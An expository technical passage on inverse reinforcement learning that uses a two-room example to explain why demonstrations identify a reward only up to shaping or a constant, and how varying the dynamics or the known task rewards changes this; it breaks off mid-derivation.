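# Inferring a Reward from Demonstrations When Goals Vary or When Dynamics Vary

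## Goals, dynamics and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a number for how good each action is in each situation, and an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but not for most of what people do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an older complaint that the theory offers no guidance on which reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. But people already do these tasks, so one can try to infer a reward by watching them.

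The demonstrator is the agent being observed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the observer has a log of states, actions and next states, but no rewards. Labour economists have such a log when workers choose between job offers, as do health researchers who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route. Recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

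### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. In a simple example, the states are room 1 and room 2, and at each step the agent picks one of two actions, "stay" or "switch". The dynamics, written T(s'|s,a), give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s' at the next step. ("Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.) In environment A, "switch" always moves the agent to the other room and "stay" leaves it where it is. In environment B, both actions leave the agent where it is.

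The reward function r(s,a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. In the two rooms it is 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, whatever the action. This function is the agent's goal in a somewhat wider sense than usual, because it includes how much the agent cares about things as well as which things it cares about. The last part is the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 counts for 0.5 after one step of delay and 0.25 after two. The environment consists of the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor. It does not include the reward function, so two agents can have different goals in the same environment.

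A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. Q thus lumps together what an action yields at once and what it leads to.

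### Strict and soft optimality

A strictly optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q. In environment A, staying in room 2 forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and switching immediately from room 1 is worth half that. The observer therefore sees the agent switch every time in room 1 and never in room 2.

Real logs rarely show strictly optimal behaviour. Different people in the same recorded situation do different things, and a model that gives some of those actions probability zero cannot account for them. Strictly optimal behaviour is also of limited use for learning about goals, because the agent would act in exactly the same way if the reward in room 2 were 100 instead of 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that as the reward changes, a strictly optimal choice stays the same and then switches abruptly.

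Most of the theory therefore assumes a soft-optimal agent. This agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, where entropy is a measure of randomness, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). For two actions the entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same one and reaches its maximum, log 2 ≈ 0.69, if it tosses a fair coin. The number λ says how much randomness is worth in units of reward. At each state the agent then chooses its action probabilities so as to maximise the average of Q plus λ times the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, makes Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) come out the same for every action, and so

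π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The sign ∝ means that one computes the exponential for each action and divides by their sum. Better actions are more likely, but none has probability zero. The value function now includes the entropy term for the present and all later steps, and works out as

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

with the sum over actions. V appears in the definition of Q and Q in the formula for V, which looks circular, but because γ is below 1 the pair of equations has exactly one solution.

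With λ = 1, we can solve for the values of the two rooms in environment A by hand. The agent can reach either room from either room, so both rooms have the same two possible futures, worth 0.5·V(1) and 0.5·V(2). Room 2 adds a reward of 1 to both, so V(2) − V(1) = 1. In either room, the action that leads to room 2 therefore has a Q-value 0.5 higher than the action that leads to room 1, and the agent chooses it with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62.

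| Room | V | Q of "stay" | Q of "switch" | Probability of "switch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.97 | 1.47 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 2.47 | 1.97 | 0.38 |

The values are higher than the strict ones (1 and 2) because they include the entropy. A smaller λ brings the agent closer to strict optimality. At λ = 0.1 it switches in room 1 with probability 0.99, while at λ = 10 it chooses almost at random, switching with probability 0.51. The behaviour now also depends on the size of the reward. With λ back at 1, raising the reward in room 2 to 5 increases the probability of a switch in room 1 from 0.62 to 0.92.

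Rawat and Rust, who come from economics, see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of a policy. Economists, who study the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, explain the apparent randomness differently. At each step, every action carries a small private bonus or penalty, called a shock, that the agent knows and the observer does not. The agent always picks the best action with these shocks included, and only looks random from outside. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the chance that a given action is best is exactly the formula above. Kang proves that with mean-zero shocks of unit scale and λ = 1, the agent that values entropy and the agent with private shocks have the same Q and the same policy, so an observer cannot distinguish them using any log of states and actions. One can use the formula without deciding which explanation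 is right, but it depends on the Gumbel assumption, which Rawat and Rust call restrictive. Economists adopt this assumption largely because it makes the calculations tractable.

Under soft optimality, the agent tries every action sooner or later, so the observer can learn both the policy and the dynamics from a long enough log by counting. For example, out of 1,000 visits to room 1, about 620 will end in a switch. Cao and colleagues require only that the agent can get from any state to any other. Environment B fails this condition because nobody there ever leaves a room, so the observer has to watch some demonstrations that start in each room. Once the logs are long enough, the observer can treat π and T as known when inferring r, and any remaining uncertainty about r is not due to a shortage of data.

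### Why not simply copy the policy?

Imitation learning fits a policy to pairs of states and actions, and need not assume that the demonstrator is optimising anything. This is enough to reproduce the same behaviour in the same environment, but it can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the two controls in environment A swap effects, so that "stay" now moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. A copied policy still chooses "stay" in room 2 with probability 0.62, so it leaves the good room most of the time. An agent that has the reward and knows the controls' new effects recomputes its Q values and chooses "switch" in room 2 instead.

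Economists met this difficulty well before machine learning researchers did. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) criticised the use of equations fitted to past economic behaviour to predict the effects of a new policy. He argued that the equations summarise decision rules that were best for people under the old policy, and that people will change their rules when the policy changes. In one of his examples, sellers see their own price but have to guess the general price level, so they produce more when prices are higher than expected. As long as average inflation is steady, the data show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if a government tries to exploit this trade-off by permanently raising inflation, sellers come to expect the higher prices and produce no more than before. Lucas accepted that such equations can forecast well in the short run, but denied that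 this was evidence that they would predict well under a different policy.

The remedy is to estimate what people want and then recompute what they would do. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that there is no record of how Danes behave under a low one. Rawat and Rust describe how a group of economists estimated car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a tax on financial transactions raises the same kind of question, because its effect depends on why investors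 trade, and their past trades alone are not enough to determine those reasons.

The mathematical problem is older still. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the cost function that a controller minimises by watching it work, and, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), solved the case of a single input. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question into machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first treatment for Markov decision processes. They also pointed out that a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal. They called this difficulty degeneracy, and it has occupied the field since. As a rule of thumb, they picked the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest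 margin. That reward is not guaranteed to be the demonstrator's own, and for the Danish car tax or the rewired rooms a wrong reward can give wrong predictions even if it fits every past action.

### Four kinds of data

More demonstrations of the same agent in the same environment only improve the estimate of its policy, which the observer can already make by counting the agent's actions in each state. To learn more about the reward, the observer needs demonstrations that differ, most obviously in the goal or the dynamics.

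| What varies | An example in the two rooms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | One agent that prefers room 2, in environment A, for as long as one likes |
| Only goals | Several agents in environment A, some of which prefer room 2 and others room 1 |
| Only dynamics | One agent that prefers room 2, first in environment A and then in B |
| Both | An agent that prefers room 2 in environment A, and another that prefers room 1 in B |

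Ng and Russell worked with data in which neither the goal nor the dynamics vary. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward fixed and let the learner watch the agent in many environments. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), goals vary but dynamics do not, and users carry out several tasks with the same beliefs about what their actions do. The researchers knew the reward for each task and wanted to infer those beliefs.

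When goals vary, it matters a good deal whether the observer knows them. In one setting of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the environment is fixed and the learner chooses the task rewards. It can then narrow down the unknown part of the reward, provided that the available actions differ enough in their effects. An observer who only watches strangers pursue their own goals cannot choose the task rewards.

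Cao and colleagues proved that when the goal stays fixed and the dynamics vary, two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify a soft-optimal demonstrator's reward up to a constant added everywhere. If the dynamics stay fixed and unknown goals vary instead, no number of demonstrations removes the ambiguity, though the observer can still learn other things from them, such as which demonstrations share the same task.

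## Why one policy fits many rewards

Many rewards can fit the same policy even when there is only one demonstrator, one goal and one environment, and the observer knows the policy and the dynamics exactly.

### A strictly optimal demonstrator

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make an observed policy strictly optimal when the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, derives their condition from the requirement that the observed action is at least as good as any other in every state. The agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) drops out of the comparison and only the values of the next states matter:

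Σ T(s'|s,π(s)) V(s') ≥ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') for every state s and action a,

where π(s) is the observed action in s. The values depend on the reward as well. Let P_π be the matrix whose row s holds the next-state probabilities under the observed action, and P_a the same matrix for action a. Then V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the comparison gives Ng and Russell's inequalities:

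(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

In environment A, the observer sees a strictly optimal agent switch out of room 1 and stay in room 2. With γ = 0.5, the values of the rooms are V(2) = 2R(2) and V(1) = R(1) + R(2). In either room, the observed action leads to room 2 and the other action leads to room 1. The observed actions are therefore optimal if and only if V(2) ≥ V(1), or equivalently R(2) ≥ R(1). However long the observer watches, it learns only that room 2's reward is at least as high as room 1's.

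A constant reward always satisfies the inequalities. If R equals c everywhere, every state is worth c/(1 − γ), so all actions are equally good and the two sides are equal. (In the matrix form, the rows of P_π and P_a all sum to 1, so their difference times a constant vector is zero.) This holds for every policy in every environment, so an agent with no preferences is always among the candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) excludes the constant reward by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. An indifferent agent would then sometimes stay in room 1. An action that never appears in the log must therefore be strictly worse, and the observer can conclude that R(2) > R(1).

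There are many more candidates if the reward may depend on the action too. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a formula for all of them in tasks of fixed length, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) has the discounted version:

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ·E[v(s')] − p(s,a).

Here v is any function of the state, E[v(s')] is its average over the states that action a may lead to, and p is a penalty. The penalty is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any nonnegative number for the rest. In the two rooms, v has two free values and there are two free penalties. The reward has only four entries, so the observer can rule out some rewards but cannot determine any of the entries.

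One candidate has v = (2, 2) and a penalty of 1 for each unused action, which gives the reward (0, 1, 1, 0) for room 1 "stay", room 1 "switch", room 2 "stay" and room 2 "switch", in that order. It rewards the agent for taking a particular action in each room, not for being in a particular room. Cao and colleagues mention rewards of this type, with any positive number for the observed action and 0 for the others. But the positive numbers cannot differ too much between states. If "switch" in room 1 gave a reward of 100 and "stay" in room 2 gave 1, the agent would leave room 2 to get the 100 again.

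### A soft-optimal demonstrator

A demonstrator who chooses partly at random reveals more about its Q-values. Because π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), the observer can calculate the difference between two actions' Q-values from how often the agent takes each action. In room 1, with λ = 1, the probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 give a difference of log(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5. But the observer learns only differences within a state. Adding 10 to the Q-values of both actions in room 1 would not change the agent's choices there.

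To see what this leaves open, note that the formula for a soft-optimal policy is the same as λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s')].

This is the formula for the strictly optimal case with the unknown penalty replaced by −λ log π(a|s), which the observer can measure. Every reward that fits the policy must have this form, with V as its own value function. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues adds the converse: one can put *any* function v in the place of V. For each v there is exactly one reward,

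r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s')],

that yields the observed policy and has v as its value function.

The proof has to show that v really is the value function of this reward. With r defined in this way, r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The equation for a soft value function then requires v(s) to equal

λ log Σ exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s).

It does, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the last logarithm is zero. So v solves the equation. Now suppose that some other function V solves it too, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Dividing one equation by the other gives

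exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ·E[g(s')]).

At the state where g is smallest, each E[g(s')] on the right-hand side is an average of values of g, so it is at least min g. The right-hand side is therefore at least exp(γ·min g), so min g ≥ γ·min g. Since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument at the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality at both steps, but this cruder bound is enough. Hence g is zero everywhere and V = v. The policy that follows from v is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), which is the observed policy by the definition of r.

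Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The reward has |S||A| entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. That leaves |S| numbers free, one for each value v(s). In the two rooms, the observer learns two numbers but needs four to determine the reward. On a grid of 25 cells with four moves, 25 of the 100 unknowns remain free however long the log is.

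This result is older in economics than in machine learning. Kang cites the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) for the classical treatment of what an observer can identify from choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the observer also cannot learn the reward for events that have probability zero.

The simplest choice of v is zero everywhere, which gives the reward λ log π(a|s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this reward because we can compute it by fitting the policy and taking the logarithm. In the two rooms, the rewards are (−0.97, −0.47, −0.47, −0.97). Adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ) but doesn't change the agent's choices, so we can add 0.97 and get roughly (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). This agent gets half a point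 for pressing its usual button and is indifferent to which room it ends up in. Cao and colleagues observe that many popular methods implicitly assume something close to this. These methods treat action probabilities as proportional to exp(r), which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future.

### A false reward for the two rooms

If two rewards fit the same soft-optimal policy, subtracting one from the other cancels the term λ log π(a|s) and leaves the shaping term v(s) − γ·E[v(s')], where v is now the difference between their value functions. Adding this shaping term to the true reward, for any v, gives another reward that fits the policy.

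Take v = (2, 0), which is 2 in room 1 and 0 in room 2. Staying in room 1 adds 2 − 0.5·2 = 1, and switching out of it adds 2 − 0.5·0 = 2. Staying in room 2 adds 0, and switching out of it adds 0 − 0.5·2 = −1.

| | Room 1 "stay" | Room 1 "switch" | Room 2 "stay" | Room 2 "switch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaping term | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| False reward | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
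| Q under the true reward | 0.97 | 1.47 | 2.47 | 1.97 |
| Q under the false reward | 2.97 | 3.47 | 2.47 | 1.97 |
| Probability in A under either reward | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The false reward raises both Q-values in room 1 by 2 and leaves those in room 2 unchanged, so the agent behaves exactly as before. But the true reward gives a point for each step that begins in room 2, whereas the false reward gives the most for leaving room 1 and nothing for leaving room 2. An agent that could choose where to start would choose room 2 under the true reward, where its value is 2.95 against 1.95 for room 1, and room 1 under the false reward, where its value is 3.95 against 2.95 for room 2.

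The behaviour stays the same because the extra rewards add up to the same total along every path from a given room. Starting in room 1 and staying there forever gives extra rewards of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Switching once and then staying in room 2 gives 2 at once and then nothing. Switching at every step gives 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 + …, which is also 2. From room 2, every path gives a total of 0. In general, each step adds v for the state that the agent leaves and subtracts γv for the state that it enters, so everything after the first v(s) cancels. The agent cannot affect its starting state, so the extra rewards give it no reason to prefer one action to another.

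### One environment or every environment

Shaping comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where programmers add small rewards as hints so that an algorithm learns faster. A careless hint can change what the algorithm learns to do, so Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which additions are safe. They allowed rewards to depend on the state the agent lands in. Their safe addition is a difference in a "potential" between the current state and the next, written here as v(s) − γv(s'). It never changes which policy is strictly optimal, whatever the dynamics, because the added rewards cancel along any path. They also proved that the only other change that is safe without knowing more about the environment is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

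An observer of one demonstrator also knows the dynamics, which matters partly because some reward changes don't affect behaviour in one environment but do in others. For example, a strictly optimal agent in environment A never uses "switch" in room 2, so subtracting 50 from the reward for that action leaves its behaviour in A the same. But if the two controls swap effects, "switch" becomes the action that keeps the agent in room 2, and the agent with the altered reward will leave. Penalties on unused actions are all of this type, and Ng, Harada and Russell's potentials do not cover them. A soft-optimal agent uses every action, and every reward that fits its behaviour differs from the true one by a shaping term.

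Unlike the 1999 version, the shaping term of Theorem 1 also depends on the environment's dynamics. Since r(s,a) cannot depend on where the agent lands, the term uses those dynamics to average over the next state. For v = (2, 0), the term is (1, 2, 0, −1) in A, but it would be (1, 1, 0, 0) in environment B, where the agent never leaves its room. An agent who keeps the false reward (1, 2, 1, 0) in B will press "switch" in room 1 with probability 0.73, whereas the true demonstrator does so with probability 0.5. If the shaping term depended on the room where the agent actually lands, both actions would give the same reward in B and the two agents would behave identically. These two ways of writing the reward cannot be told apart in A.

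Skalse and colleagues treat both kinds of ambiguity together. They allow the reward to depend on the next state and prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping and what they call S'-redistribution, any change that keeps the average reward for each state and action the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, the demonstrator's choices can't show whether the reward is 2 for room 1 and 0 for room 2, or 1 for both. The same theorem covers a demonstrator who computes strictly optimal values and then errs, making worse mistakes less often, so the ambiguity also arises when the demonstrator does not value randomness.

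When rewards have the form r(s,a), redistribution is no longer possible. Skalse and colleagues note in an appendix that most environments then permit fewer shaping changes, because some would depend on the next state. Even so, random dynamics do not reduce the ambiguity. Averaging a shaping change over the next state gives a reward of the form r(s,a), and Theorem 1 leaves all |S| values of v free whether or not the dynamics are random.

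### Grades of identifiability

"Identifiable" can mean several things, depending on which rewards remain after the observer has used all the data. *Exact* identification leaves only the true reward. No demonstrations can achieve this without further assumptions, because adding a constant to the reward everywhere never changes behaviour. Some other kinds of data can identify the reward exactly. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short pieces of behaviour and, with known randomness, usually picks the one with more reward. When this person compares a single step with no step at all, the log-odds of choosing the step are proportional to its reward. In the two rooms, with the randomness at its standard scale, the person would choose the step over no step 73 percent of the time in room 2 and half the time in room 1.

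A reward is identified *up to a constant* if every reward that fits the demonstrations has the form r(s,a) + c, where r is the true reward and c is a number. Choices alone can't identify the reward more precisely than this, but this is enough to predict choices in any environment. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) call an environment strongly identifiable in *Learning True Objectives* if it allows the reward to be identified up to a constant.

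*Up to scale and constant* means that the rewards that fit have the form b·r(s,a) + c with b positive, much as a temperature might be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Strictly optimal agents never reveal b, so Amin and Singh identify the reward only up to scale and constant, even with many well-chosen environments. A soft-optimal agent reveals the scale if the observer knows λ. If λ is unknown, the observer learns the reward only in units of λ, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves every probability unchanged. Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known, and identification "up to a constant" depends on that assumption.

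A soft-optimal demonstrator in one environment identifies the reward *up to shaping*, which leaves all rewards of the form r(s,a) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s')] possible. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which v is the same in every state. The last grade is identification *up to the same optimal policy*, where the rewards that fit share only their best actions in the observed environment. A strictly optimal demonstrator in one environment identifies the reward to this grade if every best action appears in the log.

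| Grade | Another reward that fits in the two rooms | Data that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | Noisy comparisons of short pieces of behaviour |
| Up to a constant | (5, 5, 6, 6) | A soft-optimal demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments |
| Up to scale and constant | (5, 5, 8, 8) | A strictly optimal demonstrator in many chosen environments, for rewards that depend only on the state |
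| Up to shaping | (1, 2, 1, 0) | A soft-optimal demonstrator in one environment |
| Up to the same optimal policy | (0, 1, 1, 0) | A strictly optimal demonstrator in one environment |

The list runs roughly from least to most ambiguity, but some entries can't be ranked against each other. Doubling a reward is allowed under "scale and constant" but usually not under "shaping", because doubling makes a soft-optimal agent more decisive. Shaping can reverse the agent's preference between starting in room 1 and room 2, which a change of scale and constant never does. Skalse and colleagues therefore arrange sources of data in a partial order, which allows for such unranked pairs. Combining two unranked sources always leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

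Shehab and colleagues study tasks of fixed length and distinguish more finely between rewards that differ by a constant and rewards that share a soft-optimal policy. Two rewards are "strongly trajectory equivalent" if their totals differ by the same constant along every path, and "weakly" so if the constant may depend on where the path starts. The false reward illustrates the weak form in an endless task, since it adds 2 to every path from room 1 and 0 to every path from room 2. If all demonstrations start in room 1, an observer comparing the totals of whole paths would see only a constant difference.

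How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for a purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. All five grades are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator, or for imitating a strictly optimal demonstrator there.

Shaping also does no harm when we rank other policies in the same environment, which is a more demanding task. Suppose we compare switching at every step with staying forever, starting from room 1. Leaving out the entropy term, the true reward gives 0.67 for switching and 0 for staying, the false reward gives 2.67 and 2, and the reward log π gives −1.28 and −1.95, so the difference is always 0.67. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that shaping shifts the values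 of all policies in a given state by the same amount, so we can compare policies without knowing which of the rewards is the true one, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor do not change. Rewards that share only an optimal policy may not preserve these differences. For example, the reward (0, 1, 1, 0) has the same best actions, but makes switching at every step worth 1.33 and staying worth 0.

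To answer questions about the reward itself, researchers need a way to choose among the candidates. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one by least squares and proves how accurately one can estimate it from a finite log. Such guarantees concern the selected reward, and a longer log does not help determine whether the demonstrator has that reward.

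### A model that one environment cannot refute

Theorem 1 applies to any policy that gives every action a positive probability. It does not require the observed agent to be soft-optimal, or even to have goals. If the agent picks its actions by rolling dice, then for every function v there is a reward under which its policy is soft-optimal. An observer who sees only one environment therefore cannot find evidence against the assumption that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, and a perfect fit is not evidence for it.

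Someone who prefers room 1 as strongly as the demonstrator prefers room 2, but who wrongly believes that the effects of the two controls in environment A are swapped, will choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator. In room 1 this person wants to remain, so they press "switch" with probability 0.62. In room 2 they want to leave, so they press "stay" with probability 0.62. An observer who assumes that this person has correct beliefs and a reward that depends only on the room will wrongly conclude that they prefer room 2, even though the observer's model fits every action in the log.

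*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that any policy that gives every action some probability can be explained as soft-optimal for some reward. If the demonstrator did not choose actions that way, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the demonstrator's own. A second environment can reveal that the soft-optimality assumption is wrong, because Cao and colleagues' result for two environments allows for cases where no single reward fits both policies. Whether this test is available depends on how the two sets of dynamics differ. A rank condition on their transition matrices determines when the pair identifies the reward up to a constant.

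Tasks of fixed length are an exception if the reward does not change over time. An agent near the end of a task has less future to consider, so its policy can change from step to step, and a single reward has to explain all of these policies. Shehab and colleagues give an exact test for whether such a reward exists. Suppose that an agent in environment A tosses a coin in both rooms at the last step. The two actions must then have the same reward within each room. At the step before, the agent should favour whichever action leads to the better room, which is the same room wherever the agent is. If it instead favours "switch" in both rooms, no fixed reward can explain its behaviour. If the reward may differ from one step to the next, Cao and colleagues show that v can again be chosen freely, now with a separate value for each state at each step, and that every policy that gives all actions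 some probability is again soft-optimal for some reward.

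## When goals vary and the dynamics are fixed

Observing agents with different goals under the same dynamics does not separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to. We can derive this in a few lines from Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, which concerns a single policy.

### Why more goals do not help

Suppose n demonstrators act in one environment, with the same dynamics and discount factor. Demonstrator i is soft-optimal for its own reward r_i. The observer knows the environment, λ and all n policies exactly, but knows nothing else about the rewards.

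Choose any function v of the state and form the shaping term F(s,a) = v(s) − γ·E[v(s')]. It depends on v, the dynamics and the discount factor, but not on anyone's reward, so the same F is a shaping term for all n demonstrators. As in the case of a single demonstrator, adding F to r_i raises every Q-value in state s by the same amount, v(s), so demonstrator i's policy stays the same. (So would the best actions of a strictly optimal agent.)

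This is true for each demonstrator separately, so the rewards r_1 + F, …, r_n + F produce the same n policies as the true rewards, however large n is.

Take v = (2, 0) in environment A, as before, and add a second demonstrator whose goal is to be in room 1.

| | Room 1 "stay" | Room 1 "switch" | Room 2 "stay" | Room 2 "switch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, "be in room 2" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
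| True reward, "be in room 1" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping term | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| False reward, "be in room 2" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| False reward, "be in room 1" | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability, "be in room 2", either reward | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Probability, "be in room 1", either reward | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The two true rewards differ by (1, 1, −1, −1), and so do the two false ones. The false pair would therefore still fit even if the observer knew exactly how the two goals differ.

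Without such help, adding goals leaves more numbers undetermined, because each demonstrator can have its own v. On the grid of 25 cells with four moves, each new goal adds 100 unknowns, but its policy determines only 75 independent numbers. One goal therefore leaves 25 numbers free, and ten goals leave 250.

The observer can still pool the demonstrations statistically. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each task's reward comes from a common distribution, and infers that distribution and the individual rewards together. If the logs are short, what the observer learns about one task then helps with the others. But every possible log is as probable under the true family in the table as under the false one, so by Bayes' rule no amount of data changes the observer's odds between them. The paper also proves an error bound that shrinks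 roughly as 1/√K, but K is the number of policies that the computer samples, so the bound is about computation and does not remove the ambiguity.

### Known additions to an unknown reward

Sometimes the learner knows part of each goal. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh consider a person who performs many tasks with the same background preferences in each. When parking a car, for instance, the person wants to get into the space (the task reward, which the learner knows) but also doesn't want to box in the neighbours (the background reward, which it doesn't know). The person's behaviour is strictly optimal for the sum of the two rewards. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If this policy is worse than the person's own by more than a tolerance ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what to do.

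In their first theorem, the learner chooses the tasks and uses one environment throughout. Every state except a reference state has an action that stays put and an action that leads to the reference state, where the agent remains. The learner adds a known reward to a state and observes whether the person stays or leaves. If the person stays, the background reward plus the known reward is at least as high as in the reference state. The learner then changes the known reward and repeats the test, each time halving the range of possible values for the background reward. It can do this for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations grows only as log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states.

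The same method works in environment A. Suppose the demonstrator's background preference makes room 2 worth 1 more per step than room 1, and we add a known bonus to room 1. With a bonus of 0.5 the demonstrator still goes to room 2, and with a bonus of 1.5 it goes to room 1. If we know only at first that the difference is between 0 and 2, ten demonstrations narrow that range to a width of about 0.002.

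Amin, Jiang and Singh's learner identifies the reward up to a constant even though only the goals vary. This doesn't contradict the proof, because they assume that rewards depend only on the state. A shaping term has this form only if E[v(s')] is the same for every action in a given state. In their environment, one action leads back to s and the other to the reference state, so v must be equal in both, and hence equal everywhere. Under their assumption, the shaping term must therefore be a constant. If the person may also care about which action they take, the false reward (1, 2, 1, 0) passes every test with a bonus in room 1, because it differs from the true background reward by a shaping term and adding the known bonus to both doesn't change that difference.

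The paper's other theorems differ in who chooses the tasks and whether the environment may change. Here d is the number of unknown state rewards, which is one fewer than the number of states.

| Theorem | Who chooses | Environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner | Fixed | Reward known to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations |
| 2 | Nature | May vary | At most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes |
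| 3 | An adversary | May vary | Any learner can be made to err at least on the order of d log(1/ε) times |
| 4 | The learner, task rewards only | Fixed | Reward identified if the environment is varied enough |
| 5 | Nature | May vary | Roughly d²/ε² mistakes, up to logarithms, when the person shows single trajectories |

Theorem 2 limits the number of mistakes but does not guarantee that the learner identifies the reward. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake shows that the true reward lies in one half of the ellipsoid, so the learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. The volume shrinks by a fixed factor each time, but the ellipsoid always contains a small region around the true reward, so the learner can make only finitely many mistakes. On the grid of 25 cells with ε = 0.1, the bound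 is about 6,300 mistakes. The learner of Theorem 1, which chooses its own tasks, would need four demonstrations. If the same task keeps recurring in the same environment, the learner never discovers the reward, but it can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes.

Theorem 4 comes closest to this section's question, because the environment is given and only the task rewards change. Its condition concerns how much time each policy spends in each state. If some combination of state rewards earns the same total under every policy, no task reward can reveal how much the person cares about that combination. Such a combination is a shaping term that depends only on the state, at least for the states the person can reach. In environment B nobody leaves a room, so every policy spends the same time in each state and the learner finds out nothing.

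For rewards that may depend on the action, we can work out exactly how much known additions are worth. Suppose that two background rewards c and c' lead to the same best actions whatever reward we add. Choose the addition −c. An agent with background reward c now has a reward of zero everywhere and is indifferent between all actions. An agent with background reward c' has the reward c' − c and must be indifferent too, so every action in a state has the same Q-value:

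c'(s,a) − c(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')] = V(s).

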